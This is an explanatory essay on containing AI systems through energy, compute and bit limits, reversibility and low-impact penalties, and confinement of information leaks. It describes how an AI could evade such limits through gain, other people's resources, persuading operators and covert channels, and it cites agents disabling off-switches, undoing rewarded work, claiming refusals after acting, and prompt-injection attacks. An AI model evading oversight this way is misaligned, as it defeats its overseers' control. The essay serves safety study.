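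A limit enforced closer to the motors depends on fewer programs working correctly. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes capping the thrust and movement of drones and ground vehicles with small circuits beside the actuators, which would work independently of the software. The design has no prototype or measurements, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

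### How an energy cap slows growth

Energy caps are most effective against machinery that builds more machinery. If one kilogram of such machinery doubles its mass every week, after 40 weeks it will have grown to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) kilograms, or about a billion tonnes.

Now suppose that building each kilogram takes 100 megajoules and that the machinery can never draw more than 10 kilowatts. Ten kilowatts supply 864 megajoules a day, enough to build 8.64 kilograms. At first the cap makes no difference, because a small amount of machinery needs less than 10 kilowatts to double in a week. The machinery reaches the cap after about six and a half weeks, when it weighs 87 kilograms. From then on it gains at most 8.64 kilograms a day, however much of it there is. After 40 weeks it weighs about 2.1 tonnes.

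The cap turns exponential growth into linear growth without requiring a definition of a dangerous machine. It also gives people time to respond, since an inspector who arrives a month late finds a quarter of a tonne more machinery rather than 16 times as much.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the power cap is low enough to keep growth slow. The enzyme laboratory's data centre is allowed to draw 10 megawatts because computing needs a lot of electricity. If the robotic bench could use all that power to build machinery, using the same energy per kilogram, it could add 8.6 tonnes a day. Growth would still be linear, but it would be fast. A separate, much lower power cap on the bench would prevent this, as would a limit on the raw materials entering the building.

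The other assumption is that all the energy passes through the meter. Machinery that builds its own solar panels gets more power as it grows, so a cap on grid electricity would not stop it from growing exponentially. The same is true if it can burn fuel or digest plants. The cap has to cover energy from every source, which is much easier to enforce inside a sealed building than in a field.

### Gain

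The main weakness of all these limits is gain, the ratio of the energy or effect released in the world to the energy or signal that triggered it. A cap on the energy a system uses does not limit how much energy stored by other people it can release.

For example, suppose a one-tonne sluice gate holds back a million tonnes of water, 50 metres above a valley. Raising the gate by one metre takes about 10 kilojoules, which the data centre draws every millisecond. The falling water releases about 490 gigajoules, roughly 50 million times as much. An energy cap high enough to let the data centre run could not stop it from opening the gate.

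Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, has an equation that makes this precise. In simplified form, the total effect of a system on its surroundings is

W = E − ΔS.

Here E is the energy that the system sends out across its boundary, and ΔS is the change in the usable energy stored outside, compared with the case where the system sends out nothing. Opening the gate gives E = 10 kilojoules and ΔS = −490 gigajoules, so almost all of W comes from the reservoir. An energy cap limits E, but ΔS depends on what other people have built and left within the system's reach.

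Distance limits have the same weakness, since a machine's effects can travel much further than the machine. The robotic bench could stay within 2 metres of its centre while a radio signal from it opens a gate on another continent. In Fagan's equation, the relevant surroundings are everything a signal moving at the speed of light could have reached. Light could cross the Earth's diameter in about a twentieth of a second, so the laws of physics put no useful limit on how far an effect can spread.

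Matter can have gain too. An enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up, and the reacting chemicals supply the energy. Suppose each enzyme molecule converts 1,000 other molecules a second, each with one five-hundredth of its mass. The 10 grams that may leave the laboratory each week could then process about 1.7 tonnes of material in a day, if the enzyme lasted that long. Enzymes are useful in industry for this reason, but it also makes the weight of a delivery a poor measure of its effects.

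Agents that copy themselves are harder still to limit. A sluice gate's gain is large but finite, and an engineer can calculate it from the volume of the reservoir. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. After 40 doublings its descendants weigh about 1 gram, and after 80 they would weigh more than a million tonnes if their food lasted. Food, competitors and immune systems stop real bacteria long before that, but those limits lie outside the laboratory. The energy cap that slowed the self-building machinery does not help, because bacteria feed on whatever they find once they escape.

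A weekly allowance of 10 grams would let about 10 trillion bacteria out, and one may be enough to start an outbreak. To stop self-copying agents by weight alone, the operators would have to set the limit below the weight of a single cell, which would in effect ban all deliveries.

One reply is to guard the high-gain devices themselves, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for DNA synthesisers and drones. The motor on a dam's gate could be designed to run only with a key, or with a proof that the valley below is empty. This works well for dams, which are few, easy to find and already have owners who want them guarded. The AI could still use energy for everything else.

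Omohundro acknowledges a drawback, which is that someone must list the devices. Part of the list can be written in physical terms. For example, a rule could require guards on anything that stores more than 10 gigajoules of energy. It would include reservoirs and fuel depots, and leave out cars, whose full tanks hold less than 2 gigajoules. But it would also include a tonne of flour, which stores about 15 gigajoules of chemical energy and is seldom dangerous, and it would miss a vial of smallpox virus, which stores less energy than a biscuit. Someone has to know what viruses do to people to include the vial and exclude the flour. Messages may be the triggers that take the least energy, and no inventory of equipment includes everyone who might act on one.

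### Caps on computing, money and running time

Caps on computing, money and running time are meant to limit a system's power more generally. Power here means the range of outcomes the system could bring about if it tried, which is roughly the size of its reachable set. Nobody knows how to measure this directly for an AI that acts in the wider world, but resources are easier to measure. Somebody with 1,000 dollars can do everything the same person could do with 100, by leaving the rest unspent. Adding resources therefore never shrinks the reachable set, which means a cap can't enlarge it. Ambitious plans, such as building a factory or running thousands of copies of an AI, also tend to need a lot of resources, whatever their purpose.

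Resource use is still only a proxy for power, because a system with gain can turn a small input into a large effect. A cap on resources rules out plans that need more than the cap, but almost any cap would allow a plan that opens a sluice gate, which takes little energy and releases a lot of water.

The three kinds of cap also restrict different things. A cap on money limits how much work and equipment the system can buy from others. A limit on running time restricts how many steps one copy of the system can take. At the speeds Cardenas and colleagues measured, for example, a language model could give a robot about 1,600 to 2,800 commands in an hour. But a time limit does not stop a thousand copies from working at the same time during that hour, so it has to be combined with a cap on computing.

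The enzyme laboratory's computing cap of 10²³ arithmetic operations a day leaves room for a great deal of planning. If a language model needs 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), it can produce 50 billion tokens a day under the cap. That is as much text as five million people would produce if each wrote 10,000 tokens.

A fixed cap on computing also allows more each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, known as algorithmic progress. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the cap allows results that would have needed gᵗ times as much computing at the start.

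Published rates differ widely. Those in work from December 2025 by Ho and colleagues and by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, include 3 times and 16 times a year. At 3 times a year, the laboratory could do 27 times as much under the same cap after three years. At 16 times a year, it could do about 4,100 times as much. To keep the cap equally strict, the operators would have to lower it over those three years to 3.7 × 10²¹ operations a day at the lower rate, or to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ at the higher rate.

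Suppose a dangerous ability currently needs a thousand times more computing than the cap allows. That safety margin would disappear after about six years and four months at the slower rate, and after two and a half years at the faster one.

These calculations assume that progress continues at the same speed, applies to the ability in question, and reaches the sealed system. The operators could slow the erosion by refusing to install new software. But an AI that can do research might find some of the improvements itself, and the text line that carries instructions in could also carry a description of a better algorithm.

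A cap on a data centre's electricity weakens faster than a cap on its operations, because newer chips also perform more operations per joule. A limit on kinetic energy does not weaken in this way, because a 20-joule blow from a robot arm will be no harder in ten years, whatever software controls the arm.

The last difficulty is accounting for resources that belong to other people. Suppose the AI in the enzyme laboratory asks an operator to run a simulation on a university's computers. The data centre's meter does not count those operations, although they serve the AI's plan. Using hardware that needs permission tokens leaves the same gap, since the university's computers may not need any. Similarly, an AI with a budget of 1,000 dollars could persuade a company to spend a million.

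Counting everything that other people do as a result would close the gap but create a new problem. If the AI designs a good detergent enzyme and a company builds a factory to produce it, the resources used to build the factory would count against the AI's budget. Any useful design would then exceed the cap. Whoever does the accounting would also have to estimate what the company would have used anyway, which requires a model of the company's decisions as well as a meter.

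A middle option is to count only the resources that the AI controls, whoever owns them. This would include a stolen cloud account and exclude the detergent company. But if an operator willingly does whatever the AI suggests, someone would have to answer the social question of who is in control.

### Can conservation laws provide the limits?

Fagan proposes to derive safety from physics, starting with conserved quantities such as energy, electric charge and angular momentum. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Fagan argues that a similar minimum applies to other conserved quantities.

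If Landauer's principle holds, an energy cap also caps ordinary computing, but very loosely. The laboratory's 864 gigajoules a day would be enough to erase about 3 × 10³² bits. Even if every arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, the principle would allow three million times as many operations as the laboratory's own cap does. Computers that erase almost nothing are possible in principle and could do still more, so the useful limit comes from the operators' meter.

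Fagan defines the intelligence of a system as its effect on the world divided by the amount of information it irreversibly processes. A system that destroys its own useful internal structure, such as its memories, has to process more information to rebuild it, so over a long period it scores lower than a system that keeps its structure intact. Fagan concludes from this that physics biases intelligent systems towards preserving themselves.

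The first part of the argument follows from the definitions, provided that the system needs the lost structure again. A system that falls apart after finishing its task has no need to rebuild. The conclusion about real systems also assumes that they evolve towards higher scores, which Fagan offers as a conjecture. Even if the conclusion were true, it would not be reassuring, because a system that tends to preserve itself may be difficult to switch off. The score also rewards producing large effects with little information, so a one-bit command that opens the sluice gate counts as highly intelligent.

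To address the danger, Fagan proposes designing "symbiotic" relationships between people and AI. Each partner's ratio is the useful work it does divided by the amount of information it preserves internally. The relationship is symbiotic if neither partner's ratio is lower than it would be alone, and at least one is higher. Fagan says the aim is for AI to achieve more without eroding the internal structure of the people who work with it.

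The ratio does not ensure that aim is met. Suppose an operator comes to rely on the AI, forgets half of what she knew, and still does the same amount of useful work. Her ratio has doubled, so the relationship can pass the test despite her loss of knowledge. Someone also has to decide which work counts as useful, because Fagan's equations take the goal as given. The theory describes gain precisely and gives a lower bound on the physical resources computing requires, but it does not supply a limit that would keep an AI safe.

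## What can a requirement of reversibility or low impact rule out?

Caps on energy, distance and computing keep a machine's reachable set small. A reversibility requirement is meant to stop the machine from putting states out of reach. It can catch some cases that a cap misses, such as opening the sluice gate above the valley. Nobody can undo the damage of a flood, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out opening the gate, provided the world model includes the valley.

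A low-impact requirement is broader than a reversibility requirement, because the system has to change the world as little as possible compared with a baseline, whether or not anyone could undo the changes.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

In thermodynamics, a process is reversible only if it produces no entropy, roughly a physical measure of disorder, and almost no real process meets that condition. A data centre that turns 10 megawatts of electricity into heat at room temperature produces about 33,000 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, and no later action can destroy it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* argues more broadly that any action, or inaction, keeps changing the future in subtle but irreversible ways. Requiring thermodynamic reversibility would involve no social concepts, but it would forbid everything the laboratory does.

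Of the three meanings, only exact restoration, a return to the same state, gives a property that is both usable and concept-light. A "state" here is a written list of variables with tolerances. For the bench room, the list might give the position of every tube to the nearest millimetre and the temperature of every fridge to the nearest degree. People have to choose the variables, but cameras and thermometers can then check them.

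People also call an action reversible if they can get back to a state they accept as equivalent, such as when a shop refunds a purchase or someone replaces a broken mug with an identical one. Whether the new mug is equivalent depends on who gave its owner the old one, so this meaning is concept-laden.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports the same distinction in a database. A program created a table that numbers its rows automatically and then deleted it. The deletion left an empty internal table that had not been there before. Most users would never notice the leftover table, but somebody has to decide that it doesn't matter before the deletion can count as a reversal.

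Even exact restoration covers only the listed variables. If the laboratory's AI sends a tube of toxin out through the hatch and the operators restock the bench, the room is back in its morning state, which satisfies the reversibility limit even though the toxin is outside.

### Relative reachability

The simplest rule would forbid an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, to do anything irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that such an agent could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. They therefore use a penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh:

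total reward = task reward − β × d(s; b).

Here s is the state that the agent has brought about, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

d(s; b) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

N is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(y; x) is 1 if the agent can get from y to x and 0 if it can't. Because of the "max", the sum counts only losses of reachability.

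Suppose an agent is in the left or right room and a vase is whole or broken, which gives four possible states. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all four by walking between the rooms and breaking the vase. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only the two states with a broken vase. If the vase is whole in the baseline, breaking it makes two of the four terms in the sum 1 and leaves the others 0, so d = 2/4. Walking into the other room adds nothing to d, because the agent can walk back.

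Another version also accounts for time. R becomes γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the agent can break the vase in one step from either room, the penalty is just under 0.5 for breaking it and about 0.005 for walking to the other room.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to reflect how much damage the agent does. A penalty based only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. The relative reachability penalty grows with each broken vase, but by less each time, because each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second 1/4 and the tenth less than 1/1000, so an agent that has already broken nine vases has little reason to avoid breaking the tenth.

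### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve, but whose prospects it tracks. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action a by

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is the best total score that the agent could still get on goal i after taking action a. The agent's reward is then

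task reward − λ × penalty / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing).

Dividing by the total makes the penalty independent of the units in which the goals are scored, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the agent could score 8, 7 and 5 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 8, 4 and 4 after breaking the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, which is a fifth of the do-nothing total of 20. If the agent instead steals a master key and could then score 10, 8 and 6, the penalty is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 again, because the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses.

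Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, so that the agent will let people correct it. An agent that avoids being switched off is better able to achieve almost any goal than one that has been switched off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

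Unlike counting states, the auxiliary goals don't require the agent to work out how to get from every state to every other, which is infeasible outside tiny worlds. A world with 100 vases and two rooms already has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ states. Designers can also choose goals that matter to them, such as making products with the factory's equipment, and the agent will then avoid damaging anything those goals depend on.

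The goals don't have to be well chosen, however. Turner and colleagues picked theirs at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their tests. They argue that this works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Wrecking a machine, for example, makes most goals that involve it harder to achieve, so protecting the agent's ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also protects its ability to achieve many others, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

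### Tests in small worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, in each of which the agent had at most 20 steps to earn 1 point, usually by reaching a goal square. If it caused a particular side effect on the way, it lost 2 points from a score it could not see.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
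|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

This comparison disadvantages relative reachability more than is apparent, because the version tested counted only losses and used a different baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their choices on both points.

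Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar comparison of penalties and baselines. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. In a world where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, agents with relative reachability or auxiliary goals took the longer, safe path. Agents with no penalty, or with a penalty based only on reaching the baseline state, pushed the box into the corner.

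For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for what the designers really wanted. Designers outside a gridworld have no such score, so the results show what a well-tuned penalty can do, but not whether anyone could tune it in practice.

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

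*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of how reversible each action is with the ability to undo actions. In two benchmark worlds, the agent had over 99 per cent fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions than an ordinary learning agent. Most of the benefit came from undoing actions, which is easy in a simulation. The paper leaves real-world equivalents, for example in robotics, to future work.

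### Baselines, interference and offsetting

The results depend heavily on the baseline. One natural choice is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents with either relative reachability or auxiliary goals took it off the belt before the customer could eat. In this behaviour, called interference, the agent prevents other people's irreversible acts as well as its own. The enzyme laboratory's "recorded morning state" is the same kind of baseline, so an AI with such a penalty has a reason to hide the last of a reagent from a technician who wants to use it.

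Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in both cases. But it creates an incentive for offsetting, in which the agent undoes what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty continued for as long as the vase stayed whole. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

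Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, it is sometimes good for an agent to offset the effects of its own actions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

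Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that designers should allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. The agent would then lose reward by putting the rescued vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. They add that many tasks, such as running a power station, have no moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

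Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to separate the effects of completing the task from the effects of the steps towards it. The agent would have to leave the effects of completing the task alone but could undo the effects of the steps. The vase on the belt survives because the task succeeded, so the agent must leave it alone. Opening the door was only a step on the way to the shop, so the agent may close it. They worked this out only for tasks with a definite goal.

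Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline, as it is for an autopilot under ARIA's specification. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

### Delayed effects and the strength of the penalty

Step-by-step comparison can miss harm that develops slowly. Turner and colleagues show this with an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on, with later points counting slightly less. At the discount rate in their experiments, staying on forever is worth 250 points. The agent can expect 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it can still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for escaping shutdown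 is therefore 1 point, although the true difference between escaping and being switched off is 250.

The remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead, which was enough for the off-switch case. In the enzyme laboratory, a nine-day simulation would miss a disease that takes ten days to show symptoms. Krakovna and colleagues include every future step and give later ones less weight, but this requires a world model that stays accurate that far ahead.

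Lindner and colleagues point out that these simulations can also exaggerate harm. For example, if the simulated agent does nothing after it jumps, it can't prepare to land. They recommend simulating what the agent would actually do next.

They also warn that many environments are chaotic, so almost any action eventually makes a large difference to details such as the weather. A strong penalty on impact therefore stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow real damage. The range of penalties that avoids both problems may be very narrow. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a hypothetical case in which designers weaken the penalty a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction makes the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful.

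*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting the strength of the penalty while the system runs. The method extends attainable utility preservation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, and a low long-run rate does not rule out a single catastrophic failure.

### Harms that leave every state reachable

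Some harms leave every state reachable. Suppose an agent runs a data centre's fans all night, keeping a neighbour awake, and stops them at dawn. The agent can still reach every state of the building that it could reach the evening before, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. A penalty based on auxiliary goals doesn't help either, unless one of those goals depends on the neighbour's sleep.

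Both methods calculate which states the agent can reach. An AI that locks the operators out of the bench room but keeps the key can still reach every state of the room, although the operators can't. The enzyme laboratory's limit avoids this problem by requiring that the operators themselves can restore the room.

Measuring the size of a change, rather than whether anyone can undo it, has a similar weakness. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, so the AI chooses the toxic one. Adjusting the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant and a weak one doesn't change which reaction the AI chooses. A penalty would also discourage good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no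 cost.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and noted that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn how much weight to give different states. Lindner and colleagues would put the designers' values into the auxiliary goals. Either change would help with the toxic waste, but the property would no longer be concept-light.

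### Low impact over billions of features

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes describing the world by millions or billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The number of features is meant to make up for the lack of a concept of harm. No single feature captures what people care about, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not take over the world, or even start to, without disturbing some of them.

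The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through, and let V be one complete set of values for all the features. One version of the penalty is

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if X) − P(V if not X)|.

Adding features can weaken this formula. Suppose there are 20 features, each equally likely to be high or low when the AI is off. There are about a million combinations, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI then forces one feature, the stock exchange, to be high, half the combinations become impossible and the others become twice as likely. No probability has changed by more than about one in a million, so R is tiny even though the AI controls the stock exchange. Adding up the sizes of all the changes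 and halving the total gives 0.5, which reflects the AI's effect much better. Armstrong and Levinstein present their formula as one option and say that softer versions might also work.

A system that has no noticeable effect is useless, so a low-impact requirement needs some way to let the intended effect through. One way is to exempt the AI's messages from the impact penalty. The penalty still blocks every other route to influence, but it does nothing to make the messages safe.

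A more elaborate idea uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each coordinate has a low impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the operators can combine the two coordinates and hit the asteroid.

Adding up separately assessed impacts can also miss harm. Suppose that one enzyme turns a common food ingredient into a harmless compound, and that another turns this compound into a poison but does nothing to ordinary food. If a laboratory delivers both, each delivery has no effect on anyone's health when assessed alone, so the impacts add up to zero, but the two enzymes together can poison people.

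Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to what the others do, which would remove a motive to cooperate. This would not prevent two outputs from combining by accident, or because a person combined them. Checking for such combinations would require a record of everything that has left the laboratory and a model of what people could do with it.

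### Undo for software agents

Most recent work on reversibility concerns AI agents that use software to edit files, send emails or make bookings. Computers keep exact records, so exact restoration should be easier here than in a laboratory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's memory, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which may be permanent. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that putting back an agent's saved instructions restored its behaviour as closely as the experiment could measure. But the answers users had already received could not be taken back.

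Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They labelled 333 as having no effect on the outside world, for example because the tools only read information. Of the other 203, they labelled 31 (15 per cent) as exactly restorable and 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible.

These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the list and 67 were more pessimistic. The sample included all 31 tools that the list classed as exactly restorable, but he put only two tools in that class. The proportion of actions that people can undo is therefore uncertain, and may be lower than the list suggests.

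Reports of accidents also show that recovery often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected reports of agents damaging people's files. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases were unrecoverable, and another 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report serious losses, so such cases probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes.

Restoring an old copy of a file can do damage if somebody has worked on the file since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, putting back the whole file always erased the later work. A program that merged the two versions could keep that work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but had to leave the decision to a person when they were on the same line. *EvoUndo* (2026) ran 300 tasks in which an undo had to remove one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300, because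 a snapshot from before the first change can't contain the second. Returning to the exact earlier state can therefore be the wrong aim when other people are also making changes.

Another approach is to stop irreversible actions before they happen. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the agent's proposed action. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if any step scores below 0.8. Experts write the rules, including how much to deduct for losses such as a cancellation fee, so the score counts both exact restoration and outcomes the rules treat as equivalent.

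Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Performance improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting, mainly for weaker models at the airline. For one stronger model, the average score in the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks, so they show how much the filter interferes with those tasks more clearly than how much harm it prevents.

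Waghmare and Sufi looked more directly at harm, using recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attackers had hidden instructions in material that the model read, and in 29 cases the researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack. Their filter would have paused all 29 actions for human approval, while a simpler filter that paused everything except reading would have caught 18. Their filter caught the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the address that an agent requests can contain stolen data.

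The drawback was 1,904 requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs, or about one for every five actions. People who have to approve that many requests may stop reading them, though the study did not test this.

Leaving the decision to the agent is less reliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they should decline. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Newer models may do better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

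The wording of a filter's rules matters too. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule against permanent deletion that doesn't cover overwriting a file, although overwriting destroys the old contents just as thoroughly. One version of the rule leaves overwriting to a separate rule and counts a deletion as permanent even if a backup exists. Both choices are reasonable, but neither follows from whether anyone can recover the data.

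*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still. *Cordon* (2026) avoids the need to undo effects by having the agent work on a private copy of its files and holding outgoing actions, such as emails, in a queue. It releases nothing until the whole task has passed a check. A queued email can be deleted, but its effect on the recipient can't be undone once it is sent, so the check has to catch any harmful message before its release.

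## How much harm can a system do through a limited number of bits?

A system limited to B bits can send one of 2ᴮ possible messages, so one bit allows 2 messages and 20 bits allow about a million. Nobody can make a reader forget a harmful message, so the aim is to give the system so few messages to choose from that a harmful one is unlikely to be among them.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists first studied such limits as a way to keep secrets. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program has to read the data to do its job, but the customer wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

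The program could write the data to a file that its owner can open, or send a message. If these routes are blocked, it can still leak data through the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. For example, it could encode data in the amount by charging $100.37 instead of $100.52. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that stopping it completely would take much more. The program could also signal by slowing the computer down, an example of a covert channel.

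Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. He suggested an easier option for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting the rate at which these channels carry information. The enzyme laboratory's limit of 10,000 bits a day is a compromise of this kind. Like the bill, the text line has a legitimate purpose, but the system could use it to send other information.

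### Noninterference, capacity and leakage

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer precisely defined a system with no leaks. Their definition, called noninterference, requires that nothing an observer can see depends on the information the system must keep in. SRI, the research institute where the theory began, describes it as the property that nothing one part of the system does can affect what another part can later observe. The approach models the system separately from the security policy, then verifies that the system satisfies the policy, as summarised in Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*.

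For example, let H be a secret 32-bit number and L the number that an observer sees.

- The program "L := 0" satisfies noninterference, because the observer sees 0 whatever the secret is.
- The program "L := H" violates it, because the observer sees the secret itself.

Many checking tools use a weaker version of noninterference that ignores whether a program ever finishes. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues argue that this exception can leak more than the one bit people often assume if the program also produces output. For example, a program that prints one dot per second and freezes after H dots, where H is a secret number, reveals all of H.

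Channel capacity is the greatest rate at which information can pass through a channel. A line that delivers every 0 and 1 correctly has a capacity of one bit per use. If noise flips 11 per cent of the digits at random, the capacity falls to about half a bit, because the sender must add extra digits to correct the errors. Noise slows a leak but doesn't stop it, because, as Lampson pointed out, a suitable code can get information through reliably however faint the signal is.

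Leakage is the gain in an observer's chance of guessing a secret. A random four-digit PIN can be guessed with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a receipt shows the last two digits, the chance rises to 1 in 100. This is 100 times higher, so the receipt leaks log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 for measuring a leak by an observer's chance of guessing the secret, because the usual measure, mutual information, is an average that can be low even when a leak is serious. Suppose program A prints a secret 32-bit key if the key is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the key's last five bits. By mutual information, A leaks about 4.2 bits and B leaks 5, so A looks safer. But an observer who has seen A's output can guess the key about one time in eight, compared with one time in 134 million for B.

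Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a worst-case version called maximal leakage. It is based on the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret. In bits,

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ maxₓ P(y | x),

where x is the secret, y is the output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Each term is at most 1, so a system with 2ᴮ possible messages leaks at most B bits.

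### Keeping secrets in and limiting effects

A limit on bits can keep secrets in, and can also restrict what a system can cause outside. Researchers developed the theory of such limits for secrecy, and a limit that protects secrets well may do little to restrict a system's effects.

If the parameters of the AI in the enzyme laboratory take up a trillion bits, copying them out through the text line at 10,000 bits a day would take about 274,000 years. But a single word, which reveals almost nothing about the laboratory, could persuade an operator to open the sluice gate and flood the valley. Counting a message's bits does not measure its gain, which can be enormous.

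### The 2ᴮ bound

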